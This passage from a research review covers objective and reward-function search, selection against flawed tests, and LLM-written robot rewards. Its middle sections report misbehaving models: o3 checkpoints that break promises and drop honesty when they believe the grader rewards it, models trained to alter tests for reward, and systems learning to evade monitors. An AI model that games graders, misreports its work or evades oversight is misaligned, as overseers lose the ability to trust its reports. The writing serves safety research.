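| 50 | 5% |

The first few rounds eliminate nearly all the misaligned ideas that usually fail the test. Almost all the remaining ideas are either aligned, and pass 90% of the time, or undetectable failures, which always pass. Because the undetectable failures pass slightly more often, their share grows each round until they predominate. A short adaptive search therefore does much better here than random filtering, but a long one does much worse.

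The early gain depends on the test misjudging different ideas each round. If it misjudged the same ideas every time, every idea that passed the first round would keep passing, and the figure would stay at 48% however long the search ran.

Two more complex simulations model similar dynamics. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal simulate 10,000 agents that all start out aligned. At each step some become misaligned, at rates that differ between agents, and the developer replaces those whose misalignment is detectable. Undetectable misalignment builds up slowly, with the aligned share falling roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. The selection also removes agents that become misaligned quickly, so the population grows more stable over time. With a different initial spread of rates, misalignment accumulates much faster.

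In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) gives each simulated model a set of "beliefs", each with a test score and a separate true value. Models that score well leave more copies. When 10% of the initial beliefs came from a cluster that scored well but did harm, harmful beliefs with positive scores made up about 32% of the final population. Selection doesn't account for the whole difference between these two figures, because the 32% also includes harmful beliefs from the other clusters.

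Eicher's results with mutation, where copies can also acquire new beliefs at random, are more relevant to adaptive search. Under the strongest selection, mutation raised the average test score from about 0.70 to 0.96. But with mutation, the average true value did not improve when selection pressure increased from its lowest to its highest setting; it went from −0.058 to −0.083. Changing the test questions to target common harmful beliefs did not help by itself. True value rose clearly only when Eicher combined mutation and changing questions with an evaluator that became better at telling good beliefs from bad.

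Neither simulation involves any training, and both assume that undetectable harm is possible. Clymer and colleagues think their drift hypothesis is probably false for current language-model agents, which do not seem to become misaligned by default.

Their second toy model covers training and supports MacDermott's distinction. It reduces a system to four numbers, including its alignment and the bias of the detector that measures it. Whenever the detector flags a problem, gradient descent slightly improves the alignment and slightly increases the detector's leniency, since either change reduces the penalty. In the selection model, the detector doesn't change, but the population fills up with whatever it could never detect. The training model may exaggerate the danger, because weakening a real detector could require changes that make the system less capable.

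### Low odds, weak tests and ideas that fail together

Filtering also needs a reasonable supply of good ideas and a test that can separate them from bad ones. In MacDermott's example, 1% of systems are aligned and these are only twice as likely as the others to pass the test, so filtering raises the chance of alignment to just 2%. He adds that several decent tests might together be as good as one excellent test, provided their errors are independent. Passing seven independent tests of this quality would raise the chance from 1% to 56%.

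A reader of his post objected that the ideas are unlikely to succeed or fail independently. Alignment may turn out to be easy, in which case many ideas will work, or hard, in which case almost none will. In an extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea on the list works and a 90% chance that none does. A system that passes on the first attempt then has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if the first attempt fails and the second passes, the chance is 10%, and after two failures it is about 1%, because each failure is evidence that nothing on the list works. A developer who keeps going until a system passes will always end up with one, and it will be misaligned 90% of the time, the same rate as without the test.

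Real cases should fall between this extreme and full independence. Testing helps when some ideas work and others fail, which may be the case even if alignment is fairly easy. But ideas from the same people, or reward functions from the same language model, are likely to share mistakes, so eight candidates from one prompt may amount to far fewer than eight independent attempts.

### When training on the test gives better odds

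A reply to MacDermott accepts his arithmetic and disputes the general lesson. Written as odds, Bayes' rule separates two effects of a training method:

$$\frac{P(\text{aligned} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{misaligned})} \times \frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})}$$

The first factor on the right is how well the test distinguishes aligned systems from misaligned ones, and the second is the odds of alignment before testing. Training on a test usually reduces the first factor, since misaligned systems learn to pass. It may also increase the second, so the result depends on which changes more. Keeping the test out of training protects only the first factor.

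In MacDermott's example, 81% of all systems are misaligned and fail the test. Suppose training against the test corrects half of them and teaches the other half to pass while still misaligned. If the remaining systems keep their alignment, about 50.5% of all systems end up aligned. That is about the same as with filtering, but takes one training run instead of an average of 5.6. Every system then passes, so the test can no longer distinguish aligned systems from misaligned ones, but the developer is no worse off than with filtering. Training does better than filtering if it corrects more than half of the detected failures, and worse if it corrects fewer.

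If each run is expensive, a developer may have the budget for only three. There is a 55% chance that all three fail, and the developer must then deploy a system that failed the test or deploy nothing.

The reply also argues that timing matters. Early in training, a system may be too weak to fake a test that a stronger one could fake easily, so training on the test then might shape the system's aims before it can fake the result. But a badly chosen test can make matters worse. For example, rewarding systems for admitting few mistakes may favour those that hide their mistakes over honest ones that make a few.

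When a developer has a good test and plenty of attempts, the reply recommends using the test on throwaway runs to learn which training ideas are bad, then dropping those ideas. This is close to objective search. It should beat blind resampling for the reason shown in the early rounds of the second table. The danger shown in the later rounds remains, and the reply doesn't explain how a developer could tell when the search has gone too far.

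Experiments on direct training have also had more mixed results than the 10% figure suggests. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* collects experiments in which language models trained against weak detectors tended to learn to evade them, but training against accurate or varied detectors produced honest behaviour under some conditions. Its author tentatively favours training on some tests and keeping others for evaluation.

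### Evaluators that share their errors

Holding a test back helps only if it can detect what training missed. Suppose MacDermott's developer runs a second test, as accurate as the first, on the systems that passed. If its errors are independent of the first test's, 81 of the 90 aligned systems pass again, but only 9 of the 90 misaligned ones do, which raises the chance of alignment from 50% to 90%. If the second test makes the same errors as the first, all 180 systems pass again and the chance stays at 50%.

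For this reason, *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* treats the difference between training tests and held-out tests as a matter of degree, which depends on how far their failures overlap. The post discusses a suggestion by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda that developers could train against one frozen probe (a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity), then fit a new probe to evaluate the finished system. Nanda is more worried about refitting the probe repeatedly during training, which could teach the network to represent things in ways that no probe can read. Bronson Schoen, a researcher at Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems, replied that the argument depends on having a detector that training has not compromised, and that developers may adopt such methods without checking that they have one.

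In an objective search, the candidate reward function and the evaluator can overlap in what they measure. For instance, if a candidate reward function rewards the button-pressing arm for triggering the same success flag that the benchmark uses, the benchmark adds no independent check. The separation between inner and outer search that MacDermott's argument relies on therefore depends on both what the two scores measure and which one the training algorithm can access.

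### Systems that model their grader

The discussion so far has assumed that each system has a fixed chance of passing and that only the developer responds to the test. But a capable language model can respond to it too. If the model recognises that someone is grading its behaviour and acts accordingly, it may pass a test that had no influence on its training. In the French example, it would be as if passers-by had learned from experience that strangers with translation questions hand out money, and had started carrying phrasebooks, so that sampling them at random no longer helped Alice.

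*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on its own set of thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the grader prefers one behaviour and the user or developer prefers its opposite. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. If the copy trained to believe that the grader prefers a behaviour shows more of that behaviour than the other copy, the model is following the grader over the user or developer.

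They applied this to four checkpoints (saved stages) of a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. The first experiments tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more often. When the documents described conflicts among users, developers and a fictional EU law, the results changed much less during training, so the models had not simply become more responsive to documents about authority.

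Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, although completing the task required that tool. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

| What the documents said | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards completing the task, developer wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, developer wants the task completed | 24% | 9% |

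The late checkpoint looks more honest than the early one if it believes that honesty earns reward, and far less honest if it believes the opposite. The same pattern appeared in a second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify reports. An evaluator that measured honesty only where the model expected honesty to be graded could therefore rate the late checkpoint higher. Højmark and colleagues conclude that a good score on an alignment test may no longer distinguish aligned models from models that would behave badly without oversight.

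The result comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the invented documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. It also doesn't show that o3 evaded any real objective search. But it undermines the assumption that the share of undetectable failures stays small unless the search increases it. Policy training might increase that share by itself. *Physics of RL* describes a mathematical toy model in which reward-seeking becomes more likely as reinforcement learning covers more diverse tasks.

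Flawed reward functions may make this worse. Højmark and colleagues also tested an open model that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks where it could earn reward by altering the tests. On one style choice, the gap in the grader's favour averaged 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a second model trained in this way, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. If this generalises, a candidate reward function that rewards cheating could also train policies that are better at satisfying the evaluator meant to reject that function.

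Outer selection can still catch some of these systems. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, point out that a system that seeks only training reward will sometimes act in ways that reduce its chances of deployment. If developers offer it high reward for harmful behaviour, it will accept and reveal its motivation. But a system that seeks to be selected would refuse. If developers repeatedly reject systems that accept, they favour systems that seek to be selected as well as truly aligned ones.

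### Where objective search falls

When a system fails a test, its developer can discard the system and try a new idea, work out why it failed and change the training method, adjust the method in whatever way raises the score, or add the test to the training objective. Pressure to evade the test generally increases from the first option to the last, although carefully diagnosing the failure can also make real alignment more likely.

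An objective search with independent draws is close to MacDermott's filter, especially when the trained system is, for example, a simple robot controller that can't represent its evaluator. The main difference is that the search keeps the highest-scoring draw instead of the first one that passes. Eureka's adaptive search is closer to direct training, but its five rounds may still be few enough for the gains from learning to outweigh the risks. Agents that work to raise safety benchmark scores over many iterations, such as those Anthropic has built, are closer still to direct training.

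A long enough search can remove the difference between selecting by a test and training on it. A language model that is shown which reward functions score well may infer what the evaluator measures and write that measure into the next candidate. Training a policy on that candidate would then optimize the evaluator's score directly, including its flaws, even though the training algorithm never had access to the evaluator.

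## Experiments with searched reward functions in small simulated worlds

Training runs in small grid worlds take little compute, so researchers can try thousands of reward functions and still measure each policy's true success. In most of these experiments, the evaluator has no systematic errors for the search to find. The experiments are therefore good evidence on whether a winning reward function still works with a different learner, layout or task, but only indirect evidence on whether search finds such errors.

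Booth and colleagues studied the nearly universal practice of tuning reward functions by trial and error. In research on self-driving cars, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) had found that all eight teams who described their process worked this way. Its authors knew of no work on the consequences. Of the 24 experts Booth and colleagues surveyed, 18 judged a reward function by watching the trained agent, and 15 plotted some measure of performance. Seven had caught an agent exploiting a loophole in their latest reward function and changed the function to close it.

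### 5,196 reward functions and several learners

Booth and colleagues used a version of Hungry Thirsty, the grid world where an agent must drink before it can eat. Episodes lasted 200 steps, and success was again the number of steps on which the agent was fed. Each reward function has four numbers, listed here in the order hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, and neither. Each number was one of nine values between −1 and 1. Dropping combinations that plainly reward standing at the water left 5,196 reward functions.

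They trained ten agents on each reward function with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how good each action is in each state. They then ranked the reward functions by how many steps the agents spent fed during training, and repeated this with different discount factors and learning rates. The discount factor determines how much later rewards count. A reward ten steps away keeps 90% of its value at a discount factor of 0.99, 11% at 0.8, and 0.1% at 0.5. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the agent's estimates.

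The rankings were almost unrelated. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.04 to 0.12. Even at 0.12, two reward functions picked at random appear in the same order in both rankings only about 56% of the time.

Some of this reshuffling may be due to chance, because each average comes from only ten runs. Booth and colleagues therefore retrained the most extreme cases 1,000 times. The reward function [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] gave about 94,000 fed steps over 2,000 episodes with a discount factor of 0.8 and about 13,000 with 0.99, so the largest differences were real.

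When they retested the winners, the best reward function for one setting beat a top-three reward function from another setting in 16 of 18 comparisons. Both exceptions involved the winner at a discount factor of 0.99, [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5]. At 0.8, it produced about 107,000 fed steps, compared with 88,000 for the reward function that had originally ranked first there. This looks like the optimizer's curse, since ten runs per candidate were too few to identify the best of 5,196.

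Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning and three neural-network algorithms (A2C, DDQN and PPO) on 107 reward functions that experts had written. PPO and A2C agreed most, with a tau of 0.25, and the other five pairs ranged from −0.08 to 0.13. With the reward function [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], DDQN achieved 232,055 fed steps over 5,000 episodes and A2C only 107. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C. The gap shrank by almost half, as one would expect after selecting an extreme difference.

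For PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 reward functions was the true measure, which gives 1 when the agent is fed and 0 otherwise. Shaping the reward did not help those two algorithms, though it helped others.

### Thirty experts search by hand

In the other half of the study, 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, 17 of them PhD students, each had an hour to produce the best agent they could. They chose the reward function, the algorithm and its settings, and could watch a plot of fed steps as an agent trained. Those who placed in the top ten each earned a $10 bonus. They tried an average of 4.1 reward functions. All but one of them added to or altered the plain measure of fed steps, although every available algorithm could learn from that measure as it was.

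Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy under each submitted reward function and checked whether an agent following it ate as much as possible. Of the 30 reward functions, 25 passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were as far apart as possible. The other 16 (53%) failed to encode the task in at least one layout.

One expert's seemingly reasonable reward function, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], gives the most reward for being neither hungry nor thirsty and the least for being both. An agent that stands at the water and keeps drinking gets 0.5 on every step without ever eating. The agent should leave only if a trip to the food would bring more reward than staying.

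Thirst returns with probability 0.1 per step, so the chance of walking $d$ steps without becoming thirsty is $0.9^d$. An agent that arrives in time can eat until thirst returns, for an average of nine steps at a reward of 1.0, each worth 0.5 more than a step at the water. It must then walk back hungry and thirsty, earning 0.55 less per step than it would have by drinking. In this expert's four-by-four grid, the food was between 3 and 9 steps from the water.

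| | Food 3 steps away | Food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arriving before thirst returns | 73% | 39% |
| Extra reward from eating, if the agent arrives in time | +4.5 | +4.5 |
| Reward lost on the walk back from the food | −1.65 | −4.95 |
| Average result of setting out, including failed trips | +1.6 | −2.0 |

The bottom row ignores discounting and assumes that the agent turns back as soon as it becomes thirsty. At three steps, the trip is clearly worth making. At nine, the trip loses more reward than it gains even when the agent reaches the food in time, so the best policy is to stay at the water and never eat.

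The same expert had said during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake, because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. Few of the others reasoned this way. Most (83%) assigned rewards by asking how good each state was on its own, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time.

Narrow testing made such mistakes easy to miss. The food and water could be in any of twelve arrangements, and each new agent got one at random, so an expert who trained four agents saw at most four arrangements. Booth and colleagues take these failures as support for inverse reward design, which treats a written reward function as evidence of what the designer wants rather than a complete statement of it.

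They also report that 15 of the 22 experts (68%) who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts overfit their reward functions. One expert tried a reward function that gave DDQN about 138,000 fed steps, then submitted one that gave it about 1,000.

The 68% figure probably overstates the problem. Booth and colleagues tested all of each expert's reward functions on three standard algorithms instead of the expert's own algorithm and settings. They counted the final choice as overfit if any rejected reward function beat it by four fed steps per episode on any of the three. Their formal definition of overfitting also requires the final choice to be better in the expert's own setup, but they did not check this. When they averaged over the three algorithms instead, the share fell to 11 of 24, or 46%.

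The score was the true measure throughout the study, and the plot of fed steps was accurate for the layout in use. The reward functions failed because they suited only one learner or because the expert had tested too few layouts, not because the evaluator was wrong. The study also does not vary how hard the experts searched, for example by comparing those who tried many reward functions with those who tried few. More trials might well have helped, because each new agent brought another random layout that could expose a mistake.

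### Making a searched reward suit more than one learner

A search that uses the true measure can repair a misleading reward function. In *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) start with a sparse reward for success and a designer's hint, such as a bonus for getting closer to the goal. An outer search adjusts the weight on each and scores the trained policy only on success. If the hint misleads the agent, the search can reduce its weight to zero. Their method performed well even with badly chosen hints.

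Gupta and colleagues also show that a searched reward function can compensate for biases in the learning algorithm. The best reward can therefore depend on the learner, just as it depended on how far ahead the worm-hunting agents could plan. This may explain why the rankings in Hungry Thirsty changed so much between learners.

Ferreira, Nierhoff and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Synthetic Environments and Reward Networks for Reinforcement Learning*, tested a simple remedy: varying the learner during the search. They evolved neural networks to replace either a whole simulation or just its reward function. They used each candidate network to train a new agent, then scored the candidate by the agent's performance in the real environment.

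For the task of balancing a pole on a cart, Ferreira and colleagues evolved 40 artificial simulations with the agent's settings fixed and 40 with settings drawn at random for each agent. They then trained ten new agents on each simulation, again with random settings. The simulations evolved with fixed settings gave clearly the worst results, which they attribute to overfitting. Those evolved with varied settings trained agents reliably. This comparison covers artificial simulations, which replace much more than the reward, but they report that their evolved reward functions could also train kinds of agents that the search had not used.

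### A reward signal that the agent can reset

A reward function can also fail because the agent gains a new action. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) studied this with a hand-designed reward. The main task was DoorKey, in which an agent on a small grid must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The task reward is close to 1 for reaching the goal quickly and 0 for failing.

Metoyer added a reward for satisfying three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need $h_k$ is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5, grows over time and falls when the matching event occurs. The extra reward at each step is the fall in the total drive, $D$:

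$$r_t = D(h_t) - D(h_{t+1}), \qquad D(h) = \sum_k h_k^2$$

These rewards add up over an episode to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, because the intermediate terms cancel. The total can't exceed the starting drive, $3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75$. Some researchers have proposed bounded rewards of this kind as a safer target for optimization, because extreme behaviour gains little.

Metoyer then changed an action that normally does nothing so that it set all three needs to zero. With this reset action, 2 of 80 training runs learned DoorKey, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task with a locked door, 0 of 20 runs learned the task with the reset action and 20 of 20 learned it without.

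This outcome did not earn the most reward. On 200 sampled layouts, an agent could always earn at least 1.46 by resetting its needs once or twice and also reaching the goal, but the trained agents earned about 0.7. They did badly by their own reward as well as by the designer's measure. An agent that maximized the reward perfectly would have solved the task, so the trained agents failed because they did not learn to maximize it.

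These agents pressed the reset button on 6% to 27% of steps, depending on the settings. An agent acting at random would press it on 14%, and their overall behaviour stayed close to random. Metoyer suggests, without having tested it, that agents pressing almost at random already keep their needs low and get most of the available satisfaction. The rare reward for reaching the goal then competes with frequent rewards for pressing.

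Penalizing each press of the reset solved the problem when the penalty was large enough. With no penalty, 1 of 20 runs learned the task, compared with 3 at a penalty of 0.01 per press and all 20 at 0.1. In the same configuration, the needs signal without a reset action led to success in all 20 runs, while the task reward alone did so in 11, so adding an unpenalized reset made the needs signal worse than having none.

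### Adaptive and random search with the same budget

In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer replaced the hand-designed reward with one found by search. Each candidate reward had four needs: seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping one, and opening or closing something. Each need had a weight, a refill rate and the amount the event relieved it, so a candidate was a list of twelve numbers. Weights could be negative, which generally made the event something to avoid.

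One search drew 120 candidates at random. The other used CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that samples candidates in batches and shifts its sampling towards those that scored well. It also tested 120 candidates, in twelve batches of ten. Both searches trained three agents per candidate on DoorKey and three on UnlockPickup, another task that involves fetching a key and opening a door. The score was the average success rate over all of training, so it reflected both learning speed and final skill. Metoyer then retrained the top three candidates from each search on ten new seeds per task and kept the best-scoring one.

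This is the closest that either Metoyer or Booth and colleagues come to varying selection pressure. The number of candidates is the same, but only CMA-ES is adaptive.

| Average score on the two training tasks | Adaptive search's winner | Random search's winner |
|---|---|---|
| During the search (3 runs per task) | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Re-evaluation (10 new runs per task) | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Final test (20 new runs per task) | 0.59 | 0.58 |

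The adaptive search's lead over the random search shrank from 0.08 to 0.01. Search scores were too high by about 0.10 for the adaptive search's winner and about 0.03 for the random search's winner, which is consistent with a larger optimizer's curse in the adaptive search.

The evidence is thin, however, because it consists of one winner from each search. The curse also cannot explain why the random search's finalists improved. But the two groups used different seeds for re-evaluation, and some seeds may have been easier. In the final test, both winners used the same seeds.

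The problem may also have been too easy for a stronger search to show an advantage. Metoyer's analysis suggests that a good candidate mainly needed positive weights on two needs, picking up and opening, and that neither need should refill. A random draw has a 1 in 16 chance of meeting all four conditions, so 120 draws should include seven or eight such candidates. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also reports diminishing returns from further rounds of search with simulated robots, a harder setting.

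Neither Booth and colleagues nor Metoyer measured how true performance changes as the number of candidates grows. Metoyer evaluated candidates by their success at the task itself, so the inflated scores came from noise. A direct test would plant a known flaw in the evaluator and run searches of several lengths. This should be affordable in worlds this small, since Metoyer's 1,560 training runs for the search and re-evaluation cost about $22 in computing.

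### Transfer to a task outside the search

Metoyer also trained agents on KeyCorridor, a task that neither search had used. It has several closed doors. The agent must find a key in a side room and then open a locked door to reach its target. The comparisons included agents with no extra reward, agents with a standard bonus for novelty, and agents with the hand-designed needs from the earlier study. These are the average success rates over training, from 20 runs each:

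| Extra reward | DoorKey | UnlockPickup | KeyCorridor (not in the search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.60 | 0.006 | 0.06 |
| Random search's winner | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Adaptive search's winner | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Hand-designed needs | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

Both searched rewards helped on the new task, and the reward selected by the adaptive search did significantly better than the one selected by the random search. On the training tasks, the differences between the two were not significant. So in this one comparison, stronger search did not make the reward function transfer worse. But only 4 of the 20 agents trained with the adaptive search's reward reached a 90% success rate by the end of training on KeyCorridor.

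All 20 agents with the hand-designed needs did. On that task, Metoyer had set the needs to respond only to picking up a key and opening the locked door, so they contained information that the searched rewards lacked. On UnlockPickup, where the needs responded to any object and any door, agents with them did much worse than agents with either searched reward.

The reward function that won the adaptive search rewards only the first door or box that the agent opens in an episode. That suits the training tasks, but in KeyCorridor the agent may open an ordinary door first and then get no reward for opening the locked one. Metoyer proposes this as an explanation but has not tested it. If it is right, the reward function had overfit to tasks with a single important door, and a search that included several kinds of building might have found a more general one. One new task is also too few to show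 how well searched rewards transfer in general.

### The reset action after the search

Finally, Metoyer retrained agents on DoorKey with the reward function that won the adaptive search, adding a free reset action that had not existed during the search. The average success rate over training fell from 0.83 to 0.14, below the 0.29 that agents achieved with no extra reward. The number of runs that solved the task fell from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20. Before running the test, Metoyer predicted the collapse because the first reset would give a positive reward.

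If the reset action had been available during the search, the evaluator would have given a low score to any reward function that led to such a collapse. Metoyer therefore recommends including foreseeable exploits in the worlds used for selection. This does not help with exploits that designers cannot foresee or whose effects the evaluator cannot measure.

The search may have made the reward function more vulnerable to resetting. A reset at the start of an episode gives the agent a reward equal to a quarter of the sum of the four weights, because each need starts at 0.5 and the drive squares it. Among the randomly drawn candidates, those with a positive weight on opening things scored 0.20 on average, against 0.07 for those with a negative one, and the weight on picking things up showed a similar pattern. Selecting for rewards that help the agent learn therefore tended to select for larger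 weights, which increase the reward for resetting.

The first reset yields a reward of 0.64 under the adaptive search's winning reward function and would yield only about 0.18 under the random search's. Metoyer did not test the random search's winning function with the reset action, so it is unknown whether the smaller reward would have prevented the collapse.

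## Language models that write reward functions for robots

In the grid worlds, the evaluator measured what the designers wanted, such as the number of steps on which the agent was fed or the number of doors it unlocked. Evaluators for robot tasks rarely measure everything the designers want. For example, a success flag can record that a box reached its target without recording whether the robot pushed it or threw it. Language models now run much of the search for objectives in robotics, so the field shows how automated search behaves with an imperfect evaluator.

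### From task description to revised reward

Most of these searches follow the same steps as the button-press round. A language model reads about the task and the simulator, then writes several short programs. Most of the programs are weighted sums of terms such as distance to the object, contact and progress towards the target.

A brief test run then removes faulty programs. Some methods also screen for quality, because every candidate that passes must go through a full training run. CARD, one of the methods covered in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, stores recordings of earlier attempts and rejects any reward function that doesn't score the successful ones above the failed ones. Such screens can be too easy to pass. The BIRD researchers tried one that required each reward function to give a scripted expert more reward than a random policy, and it rejected none of roughly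 600 candidates.

Next, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains one policy on each remaining candidate, using the same settings. This step uses most of the computing time. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) report in *RDA* that a single search on a humanoid robot task took 240 to 360 GPU hours.

The evaluator scores the trained policies, and the search selects which reward functions to build on. Ma and colleagues' Eureka returns the best reward function from any round, but it starts each revision from the winner of the latest round, even if an earlier one scored higher. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fixes this by keeping a pool of the five best reward functions found so far.

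Finally, the language model revises the winning reward function based on how each term changed during training. For instance, a term that stayed flat may need a different scale, and one that was much larger than the others may need a smaller weight.

*RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes fuller use of earlier results by arranging all the reward functions in a tree. A formula picks the next branch to extend, favoring a combination of high scores and few previous visits. The language model can then change the structure of a reward function, adjust its weights, borrow terms from high scorers, reason about the sequence of revisions that led to it, or write something different. It also rates how likely each reward function is to produce an expert-level policy, and this rating guides the early search. In the terms used here, RF-Agent is more adaptive than Eureka, so it applies more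 selection pressure with the same number of candidates.

### What each evaluator can observe

#### Benchmark scores

Eureka ranks policies by a formula that a person wrote for the task. A formula takes little compute and is consistent, but it measures only what its terms cover. Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024), in *REvolve*, wrote several such formulas to compare with their own method. Their formula for a running humanoid is its average forward speed, or zero if it falls within 1,000 steps, so a fast, stable gait would score highly even if it looked grotesque.

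Their formula for a simulated car covers speed, distance from the planned route and collisions. When they used their best reward function to train a car in heavier traffic, its drives ended after an average of 135 of the 1,000 steps, because it crashed or broke the speed limits. The car still scored 0.68 on the formula, compared with 0.75 for a human driver who finished every drive.

Hazra and colleagues object that anyone who can write a good formula for success could just as easily write a good reward function. This is a fair point about tasks like driving, where people recognise good behaviour more easily than they can define it. It is too strong as a general claim, because a success flag may take one line to write and still be too sparse to train on.

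#### Human preferences

REvolve therefore asks people. In each generation, ten evaluators each compare 20 pairs of video clips lasting 30 to 40 seconds. They choose the better clip and tick boxes for what went well or badly. An Elo system, like the one used in chess, turns these choices into scores. If policies A and B have ratings $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$, the expected result for A is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\sigma_B - \sigma_A)/400}}$$

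and a win raises A's rating by $32(1 - E_A)$. Beating an equally rated policy earns 16 points, while beating one rated 400 points lower earns about 3.

People watching clips cannot see contact forces or anything outside the frame, and they will probably miss rare failures. For example, if a car crashes once an hour, nearly every 40-second clip of it would show no crash.

In Hazra and colleagues' experiments, neither the searches guided by people nor those guided by hand-written formulas merely exploited their own evaluator. Policies from the human-guided searches scored higher on the formulas than policies from the formula-guided searches. In all three tasks, raters who had played no part in the search preferred the policies found with the formulas to those trained on expert-designed rewards. However, the experiments used only two random seeds. People's comments also gave the language model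 more information, so better selection may not explain the whole advantage of human feedback.

#### Vision-language models

A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can judge many more policies than people can. RDA uses one to split an instruction into subtasks. The model receives 20 frames from each of three recorded attempts and scores every subtask 0, 0.5 or 1, with an explanation. The average score determines the winner, and the explanations guide the revision.

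One instruction was for a humanoid robot to walk up behind a package, keep contact with it and push it to a target. Lee and colleagues found that a robot trained with Eureka's reward function threw the package. A robot trained with an early reward function from RDA leaned its torso against the package. After the judge identified the weak hand contact, the next version rewarded forward motion only in proportion to the contact score of the hand with the weaker contact.

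On the four humanoid tasks, RDA's policies averaged 0.70 for following the instruction and Eureka's averaged 0.47, though Eureka had a slightly higher success rate. The instruction-following ratings came from a second vision-language model, not from people.

Twenty frames from a 500-step attempt leave gaps of about 25 steps, and no frame shows how hard the robot pressed. Tests of such judges give mixed results. In *OSCAR* (2026), GPT-5 agreed with human success labels on 78 of 100 clips of real robots, where guessing would score about 50. In *GigaWorld-1* (2026), scores from a judge trained for the purpose had a rank correlation of 0.76 with human scores over more than 5,000 videos. *RoboWorM* (2026) found that current models struggle to judge physical detail and consistency between camera views.

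RDA's judge also receives the values of the candidate's own reward terms and is told to cite them as evidence. A reward function that overstated hand contact could therefore improve its own policy's score. Lee and colleagues report no such case, but *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress* (2026) gives an example where a false log entry beside the frames reversed a judge's correct verdict.

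#### Cheap surrogate scores

*EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) designs reward functions for a robot that moves through crowds, and avoids most of the training by first scoring candidates without training any policies. This first stage ranks recorded journeys at each moment, once by fixed rules that put success first and once by the total reward that the candidate function would have given. The candidate's score is the average rank correlation between the two. The second stage trains small policies briefly, and only the third trains full ones.

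The first stage cannot show what behaviour training would produce. A reward function might rank every recorded journey correctly and still give its highest reward to behaviour that none of them contains, such as circling near the goal. Brief training catches some of these cases, but not flaws that only a skilled policy can exploit.

The full results also show a drawback that the main score does not measure. CrowdNav++ is an established method with a hand-designed reward. The intrusion ratio measures how much of the time the robot gets in people's way.

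| | Success rate | Collision rate | Intrusion ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdNav++ | 89.4% | 7.9% | 4.2 |
| Eureka | 86.7% | 10.0% | 7.3 |
| CARD | 91.4% | 6.1% | 7.2 |
| EvoNav | 93.2% | 4.5% | 7.7 |

EvoNav had the best success and collision rates and the worst intrusion ratio. The same was true in a second version of the task, where the pedestrians varied less. Success means reaching the goal without a collision, so a robot can pass very close to people and still succeed. All three automated methods had much higher intrusion ratios than CrowdNav++, but Zhao and colleagues do not test whether longer searches raise them further.

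#### Automatically derived metrics

Cardenoso and Caarls have language models invent the metric as well. In their system, LEARN-Opt, one model reads the task description and proposes a metric, and another turns it into code. Three analysers built this way then examine logs of the robot's states and actions and vote for the best candidate.

The analysers receive no images, and nothing prompts them to measure anything the descriptions omit. If the task description is only to run forward as fast as possible, they will probably not measure gait. A vote removes a random error by one analyser, but all three come from the same small language model and may share a misreading.

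Cardenoso and Caarls checked the results with human-written metrics that LEARN-Opt had not used. Its best reward functions matched or beat Eureka's on most of the five tasks, even though Eureka had used those metrics to select its reward functions. The derived metrics must therefore have captured much of the intended goal. But Cardenoso and Caarls used the human-written metrics to pick the best of ten searches, which would be impossible without such a metric. They also reported scores from the same runs they used to make that choice, so the optimizer's curse probably inflates the scores.

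### Six methods under the same conditions

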